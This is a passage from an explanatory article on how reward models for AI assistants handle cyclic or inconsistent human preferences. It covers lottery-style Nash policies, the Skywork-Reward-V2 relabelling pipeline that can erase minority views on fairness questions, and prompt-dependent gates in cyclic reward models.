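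The case for a lottery also depends on what caused the cycle. If three groups of raters have consistent but conflicting rankings, a lottery gives each group some influence. But it isn't clear why the assistant should use a lottery to reproduce a cycle that comes from one person's changing attention or an AI judge's errors.

The assistant may also have better options than the three splits. It could explain the conflict between need and effort and ask the manager which matters more in her office, or openly suggest drawing lots. If raters preferred one of these answers to every split, the Nash policy would always choose it. So the even mixture is best only among the answers that developers included. Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries of online posts, with another language model as the judge, so their results don't show how people would react to a lottery over fairness.

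### Removing inconsistent comparisons

Many developers instead treat inconsistent comparisons as mistakes. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) proposes a method for making AI judges' comparisons more consistent. Its mathematical guarantees assume that there is a true ranking and that most cycles come from random errors. The paper acknowledges that this assumption can fail when answers excel in different ways, for example if one is more accurate and another more creative.

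Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, check individual preference pairs for consistency. They collected 40 million pairs and trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on the 26 million that passed their checks. In one step, an earlier reward model checks each recorded choice. If it gives that choice a probability above 50%, the pair needs no new label. Otherwise, language models judge the pair again, guided by similar examples that people have checked. A further check discards pairs that conflict with a reward model trained only on human-verified data.

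This can remove cycles, although Liu and colleagues don't describe it as a way to do so. A single score can match at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so the check will flag at least one. If the language models then reverse that choice, the cycle disappears, whether it was a mistake or a rater's considered view.

Their results are strong evidence that many of the original labels were wrong. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on the starting reward model, whereas adding checked pairs did. When they reversed the labels on some of the discarded pairs, their best model's average score across seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. If the discarded labels had been mostly right, reversing them should have made the model worse.

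Better data also seems to have helped far more than allowing cycles did. On RewardBench 2, Liu and colleagues' Bradley-Terry model scored 84.1% even without the reversed pairs, while HRC scored 71.0% using the same base model. The two projects used different amounts of data, so this isn't a direct comparison of the formulas. A cyclic model might also benefit from the same data.

However, these benchmarks include many questions about facts, mathematics and code, which usually have a correct answer. On questions of fairness, the same checks could remove legitimate disagreement. Suppose 60% of raters choose the equal split over the need split, and the earlier reward model predicts this accurately. It gives the minority's choice a probability of 40%, so every record from the minority goes to the language models for another judgement. If the language models always choose the equal split, every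 record will favour it, and developers would train the assistant on data that no longer shows that 40% of raters disagreed.

Developers could decide whether to keep a cycle by showing the same raters all three pairs again, as Birnbaum did with gambles. If the raters repeat the cycle much more often than expected from their mistake rate, removing it would misrepresent their preferences.

### Reward models that adjust to the prompt

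A cycle may also result from combining judgements about different situations, such as offices where Luis had helped Dana and offices where he had refused. In that case, developers should add the missing facts to the prompt instead of modelling the cycle or removing it.

GPM and HRC both include a component called a gate, which adjusts the effect of the positions based on the prompt. In the circle example, doubling their effect raises each 70% preference to 85%, while reducing it to zero makes every pair 50–50. If a prompt states that company policy requires equal bonuses, HRC's gate could switch off the cyclic part and leave the score to favour the equal split. The gate can't reverse a preference, but the positions can also change with the prompt.

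Huang and colleagues tested four versions of HRC without the prompt-dependent gate. Three lost 0.4 to 1.1 points on RewardBench 2, and one gained 0.4. Adjusting to the prompt may therefore help slightly, but this benchmark covers areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. It doesn't test whether a model changes its verdict about fairness when a person's past conduct or options change.

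The ultimatum game experiments could provide such a test. Developers could train several kinds of reward model on responders' decisions for some of Hinz and Nicklisch's 12 menus, then check how well each model predicts decisions for the others. If a Bradley-Terry model with the full menu in the prompt predicted those decisions as well as a general pairwise model did, the general model's extra flexibility would be unnecessary for that kind of judgement.

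Labels can also depend on context that the reward model isn't given. For each pair, Liu and colleagues had a language model write a guideline for judging the answers and notes on how subjective and controversial the question was. In one experiment, having annotators check the training data raised a reward model's average score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the answers, by 1.1 when they also saw the notes and guidelines, and by 3.2 when they followed the full procedure, which also let them use search engines and other tools.

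But the reward model receives only the conversation and an answer. If the guideline for Dana and Luis's bonus is to put need first, people may choose the need split for that reason, but the reward model receives their choice without the guideline. It may be able to infer some guidelines from the prompt. When it can't, the guideline is hidden context, and two identical requests with different guidelines can get opposite labels.
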